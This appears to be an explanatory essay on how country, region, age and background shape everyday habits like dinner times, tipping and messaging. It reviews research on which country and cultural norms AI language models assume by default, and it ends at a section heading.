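Much of this dispute arises because averaging cancels out individual differences. Suppose that country explains 10% of the variance between individuals, with 1 unit of variance between countries and 9 within them. If people in a country differ only at random, averaging them in groups of 100 shrinks the within-country part to 9/100. Country then explains 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 92%, of the variance between group averages, even though individuals differ as much as before.

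Akaliyski and colleagues also rightly point out that the individual figures somewhat understate how much country matters, because a person may answer the same question differently the second time, and this noise counts as variation within the country. Averaging by country, as they do, suits a company choosing one default for all its Spanish users. But an agent booking a table for Inés needs the individual figures, because averaging removes her differences from other Spaniards along with the noise.

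### Habits follow borders more closely than values do

Two people can care equally about family but eat dinner five hours apart, so shared values don't guarantee shared habits. Taras and colleagues limit their own findings to work-related values. They expect a lawyer in Manhattan to share more of these values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away, but they say country may be the best proxy for language, food tastes and traditions.

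*Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”* (Saucier, Kenner and colleagues, 2015) compared students' responses to 281 statements on many topics across 30 countries. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) made a similar comparison using World Values Survey answers from nearly 88,000 people in 59 countries.

| Topic | Variance explained by country | Source |
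|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and devotion | 34% | Saucier and colleagues |
| Attitudes to sexuality | 31% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Conventional ways of doing things | 22% | Saucier and colleagues |
| All 281 statements | 12% | Saucier and colleagues |
| Views of science and technology | 9% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Values | 8% | Saucier and colleagues |
| Personality | 7% | Saucier and colleagues |

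The row on conventions is closest to everyday requests. It covers, for example, whether people drink often and whether a mother sleeps beside her child after the child turns two. These statements began "In this society", so the students were describing their compatriots rather than themselves, which could make them agree more with one another. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for similarly worded statements about how strict a country's norms are is only 7%.

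Knowing a person's country improves an agent's guesses by less than these percentages. If country explains a share s of the variance, knowing it reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − s), which is about 19% for religious practice and 6% for the average statement.

Neither study covered dinner times, but Martín-Olalla's time-use diaries allow a rough estimate. His dinner hours for nine countries range from 4:40 p.m. in Norway to 9:30 p.m. in Spain, with a standard deviation of about 85 minutes. Country would explain about two thirds of the variance in dinner times if the standard deviation within each country were an hour, and a little under half if it were an hour and a half. These within-country figures are guesses, and the nine countries include both extremes, which inflates the result. Even so, country is probably a much better guide to when someone eats than to what they value.

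### Regions within one country

Averages also vary within a country, sometimes by more than between neighbouring countries. Using the American Time Use Survey for 2018 to 2022, the statistician Nathan Yau found that dinner peaks at 5:37 p.m. in Pennsylvania and at 7:10 p.m. in Washington, D.C. That gap of about an hour and a half is more than twice the gap between Britain and Germany in Martín-Olalla's data. Tom's 6:30 table is almost an hour after the Pennsylvania peak and 40 minutes before the Washington one.

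Diets differ even more within India. In a 2014 government survey, about 75% of people aged 15 and over in Rajasthan were vegetarian, compared with about 1% in Telangana. A random group of four people would almost certainly include a vegetarian in Rajasthan, but the chance is about 5% in Telangana, lower than in the United States. An agent that applies the Indian average in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, will rule out restaurants that most guests would have liked.

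The name of the evening meal also varies within England. "Tea" is common in the north and "dinner" is usual in the south, according to the University of Manchester's *Our Dialects* survey. "Book us somewhere for tea on Sunday" could therefore mean a full meal at six or sandwiches and cake at four. The user's home region is a better cue here than the restaurant's, because a Mancunian visiting London still calls the evening meal "tea".

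Regions also differ in values. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* used answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and found that the regions differ in individualism much as nations do, partly in line with their wealth.

People still differ from one another within smaller areas. Taras and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who flew five thousand miles to study moral variation and later found more of it in a poor neighbourhood a few blocks from his university. Tests of AI systems often miss this variety because they tend to treat individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture, as AlKhamissi and colleagues found in 20 cultural benchmarks.

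### Tipping by age

Age looks like a strong predictor of tipping in Bankrate's *Survey* (2025), an annual American poll by a personal finance site. Kiplinger's *Who Are the Worst Tippers?* gives the previous year's figures.

| Diners at sit-down restaurants | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tip, 2024 | 35% | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Always tip, 2025 | 43% | 61% | 83% | 84% |
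| Typically tip 20% or more, 2025 | 16% | 30% | 40% | 49% |

Pew's survey of American tipping found a different pattern. DeSilver and Lippert (2023), in *Tipping Culture in America*, report that 38% of adults under 30 consider tipping more of an obligation than a choice, a larger share than in any older group. According to Meyersohn, in *Do you tip at a restaurant like Chipotle?*, Pew also found that young adults tip slightly more generously than older ones. The polls asked different questions, since Pew asked what people would leave for an average meal and Bankrate asked what they typically do. Young people may believe in tipping but not always have the money for it. An agent shouldn't change the tip because of the user's age when two large surveys disagree about the direction of the age difference.

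Americans of all ages also disagree about how much to tip. According to Pew figures reported by NECN, a New England broadcaster, 2% of people leave nothing for an average sit-down meal, 18% leave something, but less than 15%, and 37% leave 15%. Assuming the most common tip, 15%, would therefore be wrong for nearly two thirds of people. Income matters about as much as age, since 39% of upper-income adults call tipping an obligation, compared with 24% of lower-income adults.

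Age may be more useful for predicting what annoys people. In Pew's survey, 79% of those aged 65 and over opposed automatic service charges, compared with about 60% of those under 30. Most people in both groups object, so an agent should mention such a charge before booking, whatever the user's age. In a YouGov poll of 1,148 Americans, 49% of those aged 30 and over would cut the tip if the staff seemed unenthusiastic, compared with 31% of younger adults. An agent that pays the bill can't determine whether to cut the tip for this reason, because it didn't see the service.

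### Calls, full stops, emoji and breakfast

An agent that needs an answer from a guest has to decide whether to phone or write. When the price comparison site Uswitch surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in 2024, nearly 70% of those aged 18 to 34 preferred a text to a call, and a quarter said they never answer the phone. A text is a sensible default for that age group, though about three in ten didn't say they preferred one.

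The evidence on punctuation is weaker than people often assume. Danielle Gunraj and colleagues (2016) showed 126 American undergraduates short exchanges that ended in a one-word reply such as "Yeah". The students found the reply less sincere with a full stop than without one in a text message, but not in a handwritten note. The experiment included no older people, although newspapers have often presented its result as a gap between generations. It supports leaving the full stop off a one-word text to a student, but doesn't show how Inés's oldest guest would interpret that full stop.

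Yihua Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 523 adults in Britain and China to match 24 emoji to six emotions. Younger people chose the standard label more often for surprise, fear, sadness and anger, but age made no clear difference for happiness or disgust. British participants did so more often than Chinese participants for every emotion except disgust. A smiling face in the invitation is therefore unlikely to confuse the older guests because of their age, but a Chinese guest might read it differently.

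In American health surveys, older adults are more likely than young ones to have eaten breakfast on a given day. A hotel rate with breakfast is therefore a somewhat better default for a couple in their seventies than for students, although many students eat breakfast too.

### Being young or being born recently

A gap between age groups can have several causes. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life, as when people tip more once they earn more. A cohort effect comes from being born in a certain period and stays with people as they age. A period effect changes everyone at once, as a pandemic might. One survey can't separate age effects from cohort effects, because everyone who is 25 in 2025 was born around 2000. Repeating the survey helps, but researchers still need an outside assumption to separate all three effects, because the survey year always equals birth year plus age, and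 changing one of these always changes at least one other.

Bach (2018), in *Millennials Are America's Worst Tippers*, reported that 10% of millennials never tipped when eating out, compared with 3% of older generations. Millennials were then roughly 22 to 37, the youngest adults in the comparison. By 2024, Gen Z was the youngest group and the worst at tipping. This suggests that people tip less when they are young. But in 2025 millennials were about 29 to 44 and still 22 points behind Gen X, so either people develop the habit slowly or some of the gap will last.

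Ageing can't explain every change. Bankrate's *63% of Americans Have a Negative View About Tipping* shows that the share of diners who always tip restaurant servers fell from 75% in 2021 to 65% in 2023, then recovered to 70% in 2025. Gen Z's eight-point rise in one year is too fast to come from ageing alone, and may be partly sampling error.

Taras and colleagues found that age was a poor way to group people by their values, but decade of birth did about as well as country for two of the four values they studied. This suggests a cohort effect, but their data span several decades in which both values were falling worldwide, so some of the apparent effect may reflect when people were surveyed rather than when they were born.

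An agent needs to know whether a preference comes from a person's stage of life or their generation to keep its defaults up to date. If young people prefer texts because of their stage of life, today's 25-year-olds may want phone calls at 50, and the agent should update its default as they age. If the preference comes from their generation, they will still want texts at 50, and a rule to call anyone over 45 will gradually stop working.

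### People with more than one background

The United Nations counted about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, not including children who grew up with their parents' customs in a new country. For them, country of residence, country of origin and language may each suggest a different default.

Food preferences can last long after a move. David Atkin (2016) found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours did. They kept buying the foods of their home state even where these were expensive. Neither their nationality nor their current address would have been enough to predict what they wanted to eat.

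Bicultural people, who have internalised two cultures, may also answer differently depending on the situation. Michael Ross, Elaine Xun and Anne Wilson (2002) asked Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in either Chinese or English. Those who wrote in Chinese more often mentioned groups they belonged to and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. If a user writes to an agent in Chinese one day and English the next, their expectations may have changed too, or they may just have had a different keyboard open.

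Suppose Inés moves from Spain to Oslo and writes to her agent in English. The agent should now use Norwegian prices and emergency numbers, but her taste in food is probably still more Spanish than Norwegian. The agent can infer little from her English about where she lives or what she likes to eat, since she may use it only because her Norwegian is weak. Dinner time depends on both countries, because she may still want to eat at 9:30 but can only do so if the restaurant's kitchen is open.

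If she shares a home with a Norwegian who eats at 4:40 p.m., the agent can't look up a typical dinner hour for their household. The midpoint between their usual times is 7:05 p.m., which could be their compromise or a time when neither of them ever eats. They may also eat separately on weekdays and together on Sundays, which the agent could learn from one of them but not from either country's statistics.

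## Which country do models assume when the request names none?

Suppose Tom asks his agent to leave the babysitter a note with the emergency number on it. He doesn't name the country because he and the babysitter are both in it. If the agent writes 911, the note would work in Chicago but be wrong in Manchester, where people dial 999. Unlike a dinner hour, an emergency number is either correct or incorrect for a given country, so the number the agent writes shows which country the model assumed.

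In practice, Tom's agent may be able to infer his country from his time zone or phone number. Researchers who want to measure a model's prior remove those cues, which leaves little except the language of the question.

### The American answer in other languages

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, built a test set called LocQA from 44 short questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the shape of a stop sign?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the correct answer for each of 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 question-answer pairs. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States. English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since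 replaced.

LocQA's annotators kept hints about the country out of the questions. In Hebrew, they had to use the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would reveal that the question was about Israel. An Israeli user would probably write "Knesset", so LocQA gives models fewer clues about the country than most users do.

The US-bias score is the share of replies that contain the American answer, minus the share expected by coincidence. For a question whose right answer matches the American one in k of a language's n locales, a reply scores 1 − k/n if it contains the American answer and −k/n if it doesn't. Mor-Lan and colleagues average these scores over the questions in each language, then over the 11 languages other than English.

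One of the questions, in Korean, is "What is my international phone code?" The two Korean locales are South Korea (+82) and North Korea (+850), and neither matches the American +1, so k is 0. A model replied that the code depended on the location and gave +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan as examples. Because the list includes +1, the reply adds 1 to the score, the same as a reply of "+1" alone, while a reply of "+82" would have added 0.

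On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, for a score of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the replies by what happened to the local answer. In 17.5%, the model gave the local answer and added the American one, which they call intrusion. In 8.7%, which they call selection, it chose an answer that fits the US and some, but not all, of the language's other locales. For example, 911 works in Mexico but isn't Spain's emergency number. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, which they call erasure. When asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the US date, September 17, 1787. Most of the other American answers happened to match the local one, such as a drinking age of 21 in Indonesia.

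Intrusion is the largest group and the hardest to call a fault. The Korean reply lists Korea first and includes a note that the answer depends on the user's location. The US and Japan are sensible additions, since both have large Korean communities. If one treated every intrusion as harmless, the American answer would appear in 32.5% of replies, and the average score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.07. That is too generous, because a list that always includes the US and never Vietnam isn't neutral. But most of the headline number comes from models mentioning America rather than assuming that the user lives there.

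A model could also get a low score by being cautious. If it answered every question by asking which country the user was in, it would never give the American answer and would score about −0.26. In 18.2% of replies, the model judge found neither a valid local answer nor the American one, and models that gave recognisable answers more often had higher scores (a correlation of 0.80). The ranking of the models stays much the same without these replies, but a low score could still mean either that a model knows the local answer or that it is vague.

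For questions about language, such as the first letter of the alphabet, the "American" answer is just the English one. But these questions don't account for the result, because the American answer appeared in 41% of replies to questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the emergency number, compared with an expected 10%.

Older models seem to have made cruder mistakes. Wang, Jiao and colleagues found in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* that when people used other languages to ask about holidays or songs, GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture. Their test and LocQA differ too much to measure progress, but outright replacement is now the smallest of the three groups in LocQA.

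### Large countries within a language

An agent that knows a user writes Spanish still has 20 locales to choose from. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured which locales models favour by comparing how often a model's answers fit each locale with how often they would if the model favoured none. In Spanish, the models over-represented the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favoured the US over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, and in French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

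Population explains some of this. A locale with ten times as many speakers scores about 0.19 higher, on a scale where 1 is neutral. But that relationship accounts for only 41% of the variation, and there are some large exceptions, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has tens of millions of French speakers.

The amount of text about each country may explain the exceptions better. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the places described in a sample of CulturaX, a large collection of web pages for training models. Among the English documents with cultural content, 18% concerned the United States, 8% India and 4% the United Kingdom. Among the Spanish ones, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Honduras has both a small population and little text about it.

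### When the model has to pick one country

An agent that writes the babysitter's note can't hedge as the Korean reply did, because the babysitter needs one number. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules models describe, including when told to give only one answer. They wrote 60 prompts on public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, and gave them to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Each model was tested with no system prompt, with one telling it to be helpful and concise, and with one telling it to "Give only one answer". An annotator then labelled each of the 2,520 replies by the country whose rules it described.

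The table combines the published results for the American and Chinese models, weighted by the number of models in each group.

| Country in the reply | English, no system prompt | English, one answer only | Chinese, no system prompt | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53% |
| Another single country or region | 1% | 16% | under 1% | 1% |
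| Several countries | 46% | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |
| None, general principles only | 25% | 8% | 36% | 43% |

When the system prompt allowed only one answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts used China's. This instruction tripled the American share but barely changed the Chinese share, which was 51% with no system prompt. Without the instruction, the models usually treated an English question as one that could come from anywhere, and nearly half the time they compared several countries.

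A model doesn't need mostly American text to give mostly American answers, so the 74.5% figure is compatible with the English web pages, of which only 18% concerned the United States. Wang and Suresh ran the models at a low temperature, a setting at which a model nearly always produces the continuation with the highest probability. If the US is the most likely country at 18% and India is second at 8%, a model that always takes the most likely option will choose the US every time. Wang and Suresh don't claim to have found the cause, so this is only one possible explanation.

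Their results do count against another explanation, that models favour their developer's country. When they had to give a single answer in English, the Chinese models used American rules 81% of the time and the American models 70%. When the single answer had to be in Chinese, the American models used Chinese rules more often than the Chinese models did. All seven models used Chinese rules more often in Chinese and American rules more often in English, under all three system prompts.

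The prompts are the main weakness of this audit. "Food safety inspection and enforcement mechanisms" reads like the title of an encyclopedia entry and has no clear best answer. A real user would be more likely to write "I got food poisoning at a restaurant, who do I report it to?" and might mention the city. Titles naturally invite general replies, so the audit may overstate how often models stay general with real users.

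Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries and agencies, but some hints of country remained. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one prompt uses *xingzheng fuyi*, mainland China's legal term for asking an agency to reconsider a decision. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that script itself may signal where a user comes from, though it tested only traditional characters. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that most models it tested did better with the regional vocabulary of simplified Chinese. The 53.3% therefore applies to Chinese that appears to come from the mainland, and a user in Taipei might get a different result.

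One annotator labelled all the replies. A second relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%, which is good enough because the gaps between languages are often 40 points or more.

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite English queries that people had typed to chatbots. A model judge then checked the replies for American laws, institutions or norms that nothing in the query called for. About 9% of replies contained them, rising to 13% when the models could search the web. These rates are much lower than the audit's, partly because many of the queries, such as "Foods high in protein", have much the same answer everywhere. The rate could be several times higher among questions whose answer depends on the country. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists choosing the US over the UK among models' recurring wrong assumptions.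 *LUCid* (2026), a test of long-term memory, found that most replies to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting when the model knew nothing about the user.

### The pull of Japan

Japan stands out when the question is about culture rather than rules. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions on topics from food to politics, such as "What is the role of neighbors?", and translated them into 24 languages. Each question ended by telling the model to be brief and choose a place. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and used a model judge to extract the countries from the replies.

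Countries where the query language is official made up 66% of the possible answers on average, with 43% for Command R and 78% for GPT-4o mini. Outside these countries, five models mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. Across 10,560 questions in English, Japan came up 2,893 times, the US 2,028 times, and the UK 323 times. Japan ranked lower on politics (third) and history (fourth).

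Because the models were told to choose a place, their answers are limited evidence about everyday requests. Someone told to pick any country and describe its table manners might well pick Japan without believing that the person asking lived there. The Japanese answers show which country a model picks as an example, but they don't show that an agent would put the Japanese emergency number in Tom's note.

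But language still strongly influenced the models' choices, even though they could choose anywhere in the world. The effect ranged from 31% in English and 36% in Russian to 83% in Assamese. The table compares the results for six languages with the share of web text about countries where each language is official. The text figures are minimums, because Sahu and colleagues list only the top five countries for each language.

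| Language | Web text about its own countries | Models' answers about its own countries |
|---|---|---|
| English | at least 39% | 31% |
| Arabic | at least 45% | 69% |
| Spanish | at least 66% | 66% |
| Amharic | at least 73% | 77% |
| German | at least 78% | 70% |
| Portuguese | at least 85% | 73% |

The two columns roughly agree, although they come from different studies that counted different things. People write in English about the whole world, but most Amharic text is about Ethiopia, so a model can infer the likely country better from a request in Amharic than from one in English. This would also explain why the models in the audit often compared several countries in English but seldom did in Chinese.

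The web text doesn't explain Japan, which isn't among the top five countries in the English documents.

### What instruction tuning changes

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to look for the source of the Japanese answers. They used eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and asked the 1,320 questions in English only. The last two rows of the table adjust for questions each version left unanswered.

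| Average per model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Japan, per 100 answered questions | 14 | 26 |
| United States, per 100 answered questions | 28 | 26 |

Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs. Mentions of the US rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models, although Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that tuning sharply increased the models' focus on the US as well. When unanswered questions are excluded, the average US share hardly changes.

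The base models also had a different prompt, with two sample answers that each named a country, because a model that only continues text needs examples to imitate. The researchers discarded replies that copied those countries. When they gave three tuned models the same prompt, Japan and the US still came up often, so the prompt's wording probably isn't the main reason for the shift.

OLMo's developers release versions of their models from several stages of training, and these show that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests and answers. In OLMo 3 7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at this stage and then to 478 after further training, while mentions of the US rose from 186 to 212 and then fell to 171. In OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuning raised mentions of the US from 97 to 520 and mentions of Japan only from 64 to 130. Fine-tuning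 concentrated the answers on a different country in each model, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters more than fine-tuning as such.

Sahu and colleagues labelled 1.5 million prompts from Dolci Instruct, a fine-tuning set released with OLMo, and found that the place that came up most was India, not Japan. They labelled only the prompts, so Japan could still be common in the sample answers. Fine-tuning might also teach models to prefer a vivid, uncontroversial example, and Japan might fit that description. Nobody has tested either idea.

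The same study gives a reason tuning can so easily change a model's default country. About 65% of the general web documents had some cultural content, compared with only 12% of the Dolci prompts and under 1% of the prompts in a set for training models to reason. With so few examples about any place, a modest number about one country could have a large effect.

LocQA points to a different effect of tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues put the same three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?", before each question they gave to about a dozen base models and their tuned versions. The tuned versions had a higher US-bias score in every model family. They also tended to spread their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language. Larger models had higher US-bias scores than smaller ones, with or without tuning.

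Tuned models also list more answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in the US-bias score. Mor-Lan and colleagues think tuning teaches models to be helpful by covering more possibilities, and that the models keep choosing the US as the extra one. This would reconcile the two studies, since tuning would add the US when a model can list countries but leave the American share about the same when it has to choose a place and be brief. The studies also used different languages and questions, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as running LocQA with a limit of one answer.

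If this is right, tuning affects a chatbot and an agent differently. A chatbot's replies get longer and mention America more often, which may do little harm. An agent filling in a form can enter only one of the form's options, and a higher US-bias score doesn't show which one it would pick.

### Does the language stand in for the place?

A model that answers a question written in Chinese according to China's rules may be using the language to guess where the user lives. Or it may have learned to talk about China whenever it writes Chinese, regardless of what it knows about the user. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the language and the user's location separately.

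Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, tested ChatGPT's website in August 2026 using internet connections in four countries. One question asked for accounting software for freelancers, and was repeated six times in each combination of country and language. Asked in Norwegian from Oslo, ChatGPT named the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta every time. Asked in English from Oslo, it named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave every time, and Fiken once. Asked in Turkish from Berlin, it mostly named German products and described them in Turkish.

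So the location mattered, except when the request was in English. The Turkish speaker in Berlin got German software, but when a user in Tallinn wrote in English, ChatGPT recommended no Estonian product in six attempts, even though two of the replies noted that the user was in Estonia and that local tax rules favoured a local product. Inés, who lives in Oslo and writes in English, might therefore get better advice on Norwegian accounting software by writing in Spanish.

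This was a small experiment by someone who works for a company in the field. The result didn't hold for project management software, where ChatGPT named international products in every language. Żatuchin suggests that accounting differs because national law regulates it.

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at around 8 out of 10, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs, 20% of the Chinese, 13% of the Spanish, and none of the Hindi or Japanese. When Wong translated the Japanese description into English, the rate was 37%, so the model hadn't misunderstood the Japanese.

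Wong then added a sentence giving the patient's location. For a patient in Tokyo, the English rate fell from 30% to 7%. For a patient in the US, the Japanese rate rose from 0% to 47%. The English rate rose from 30% to 40%, a change small enough to be chance. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical habits.

The language must be more than a clue to the country, because the rate still varied when the country was named. With the patient in the US, it ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Perhaps a Chinese description of a patient in America suggests a visitor with no family doctor, but Wong didn't test this, and the experiment used only one model and one set of symptoms.

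### Which explanations the data separate

In LocQA, the audit and the study of Japanese culture, the language of a question affects which country a model answers for. Only the study of Japanese culture compares English with many other languages, and English had the weakest effect of the 24. In the audit, English also led models to a single country less often than Chinese did, except when they had to give a single answer. All three studies found that the US comes up more often than the language alone would justify, although in LocQA much of the excess comes from extra answers in a list. The dominant country varies between the studies. It is the US for questions about laws or official facts, and often Japan when the model has to choose a cultural example.

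The developer's nationality explains little, because Chinese and American models have much the same defaults. The mix of countries in the training text could explain why the language of a request influences which country a model assumes, and why models assume Spain more often than Honduras. This evidence is only correlational, since nobody has changed the text and retrained a model. The evidence that fine-tuning produces the Japanese answers is stronger, because researchers compared the same models before and after fine-tuning, but they used English questions and fairly small open models.

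The effects of the two kinds of training are hard to separate in commercial models because developers seldom publish their base models. Their services may also add hidden instructions about the user's location, as Wang and Suresh point out, so a test through the public service measures the combined effect of the model and those instructions. All these results come from requests with almost no cues about the user's country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests what models do when the conversation does contain such cues.

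## Whose tastes, manners and habits do models take as normal?

Researchers can easily check a model's answer about an emergency number, because official sources list the numbers that work in each country. But no reference book covers whether Inés should pay five dollars more to buy a gift at the farmers' market, or how warmly she should word her invitation. For details like these, researchers usually compare the model's answers with what people do when given the same task.

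### Thirty everyday tasks

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 small tasks to 100 Americans and six models. They recruited the Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model did every task 100 times, starting afresh each time, and the researchers tested whether its spread of answers differed from people's.

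On each of the 30 tasks, at least some of the six models differed significantly from people, and on 21 tasks all six did. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 came closest to people, with no significant difference on four tasks each, while Claude differed significantly on every task. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude always chose the market, the others 5% of the time or less |
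| Pay $2.50 more for batteries from a shop that doesn't sell customer data | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |
| Travel from New York to Boston | 60% took the train, 21% flew | All six always took the train |
| Suggest a new language for a Spanish speaker | 56% said English | None ever said English |
| Correct the grammar of a note in Pittsburgh dialect | 76% kept the dialect words | Gemini and Claude never did, Llama 3.1 did 6% of the time, the others at least 70% |
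| Put a list of dates into one format | 70% put the month first | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude preferred the day first |

Some of these differences matter less to an agent than the statistics suggest. A model tends to repeat the same answer while people vary, so its answers can differ significantly from theirs even when it always gives their most popular one. All six models paid extra for the batteries, which is the best single default because 70% of people would do the same. A model that copied the human split, paying extra in a random 70% of cases, would match a given user's choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Arunasalam and colleagues want an assistant to find out what its own user would choose rather than copy the split.

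The mismatch over the fruit basket is more serious, because five models nearly always made the choice that only a quarter of people made. But even this may not be a stable preference, since all six models changed their choices substantially when Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice tasks. No order made the models' choices match people's.

The models mostly suggested Portuguese or French, which may have been sensible. The request was in English, so a Spanish speaker who sent it presumably knew some English already.

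The dialect task is closer to what an agent does for its user. It called for proper grammar in a parent's note to a babysitter that used "yinz", the Pittsburgh word for "you all". If Tom came from Pittsburgh, Gemini and Claude would have returned a note that no longer sounded like him. A similar task called for a more professional version of a chief executive's Fourth of July email that ended with a line from the Quran. People kept the quotation 46% of the time and Claude kept it 27% of the time. The GPT and Llama models almost always kept it, and Gemini never did. Claude's rate changed sharply when the quotation came from another religion's scripture.

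These comparisons show how models differ from a hundred American crowdworkers, but not whose habits the models have. Arunasalam and colleagues warn that the researchers who designed the tasks were also in the United States, that all the requests were in English, and that values depend heavily on culture. They note, for example, that leaving out a title such as "Dr." is disrespectful in some regions but not in others, and they call for similar studies in non-Western countries.

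### Tips and recipes

One of the 30 tasks was to work out the total for a restaurant meal with friends, including the tip. The food came to $320, or $352 with tax. People added a 19.1% tip on average. Gemini added 18.9%, Llama 2 18.0%, Claude 15.6%, Llama 3.1 15.3%, GPT-4o 13.1% and GPT-3.5 9.0%.

Arunasalam and colleagues take a 20% tip as the American norm, which makes most of the models' tips look low. But in Pew's much larger survey, most Americans said they would tip 15% or less. By that measure, Claude and Llama 3.1 were closer to ordinary Americans than the crowdworkers were, while GPT-3.5's average was low by either standard.

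When the researchers named a country in the prompt, tips rose slightly for the United States and fell slightly for Denmark and Japan, although in Japan the right tip is usually nothing. The prompt's wording partly explains this, because it gave prices in dollars and asked for a total "with tip included", which makes zero an odd answer. Still, the models seem to have reduced an American tip instead of applying the Japanese custom.

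When asked for three main-dish recipes for ten dinner guests, with a note of the dietary restrictions each dish satisfied, the models covered between 3 and 3.5 restrictions on average, compared with 2.5 for people. Covering more restrictions is a good default for a host who doesn't know what all the guests avoid. But these counts don't show which cuisines the models chose, or whether they would suggest the shared dishes Inés has in mind for her guests.

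The closest any of the 30 tasks came to planning a week of meals or choosing a meeting time was sorting an inbox by urgency. No crowdworker gave high priority to an invitation to catch up over coffee, but the models did so 15% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. An agent that does this might offer Tom's only free hour to the wrong person.

### Which users the default answer suits

In 2024, Malaviya and colleagues tested which kinds of user a model's default answer suits. They first measured how often queries leave something open. GPT-4o sorted 3,580 queries from five standard test sets into overlapping categories, labelling 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context.

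The researchers then looked at one user attribute at a time. For age, they selected up to 1,000 queries whose best answer depends on how old the user is, and had GPT-4o answer without that information. A model judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to a child, a teenager, a young adult, a middle-aged adult and a senior. The researchers repeated this for income, cultural background and other attributes. The judge rated the default answers most relevant to Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. It also rated them more relevant to people with a basic grasp of the topic than to experts.

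Gemini's ratings were guesses at what a poorer or older user would want, so they need checking against people's. Malaviya and colleagues collected human ratings for 75 queries, 25 for each of three attributes. The correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The lean towards younger adults therefore has moderate support, but the lean towards better-off users depends mostly on one model's ratings. Malaviya and colleagues say that the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and models.

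### Assumptions about age and income

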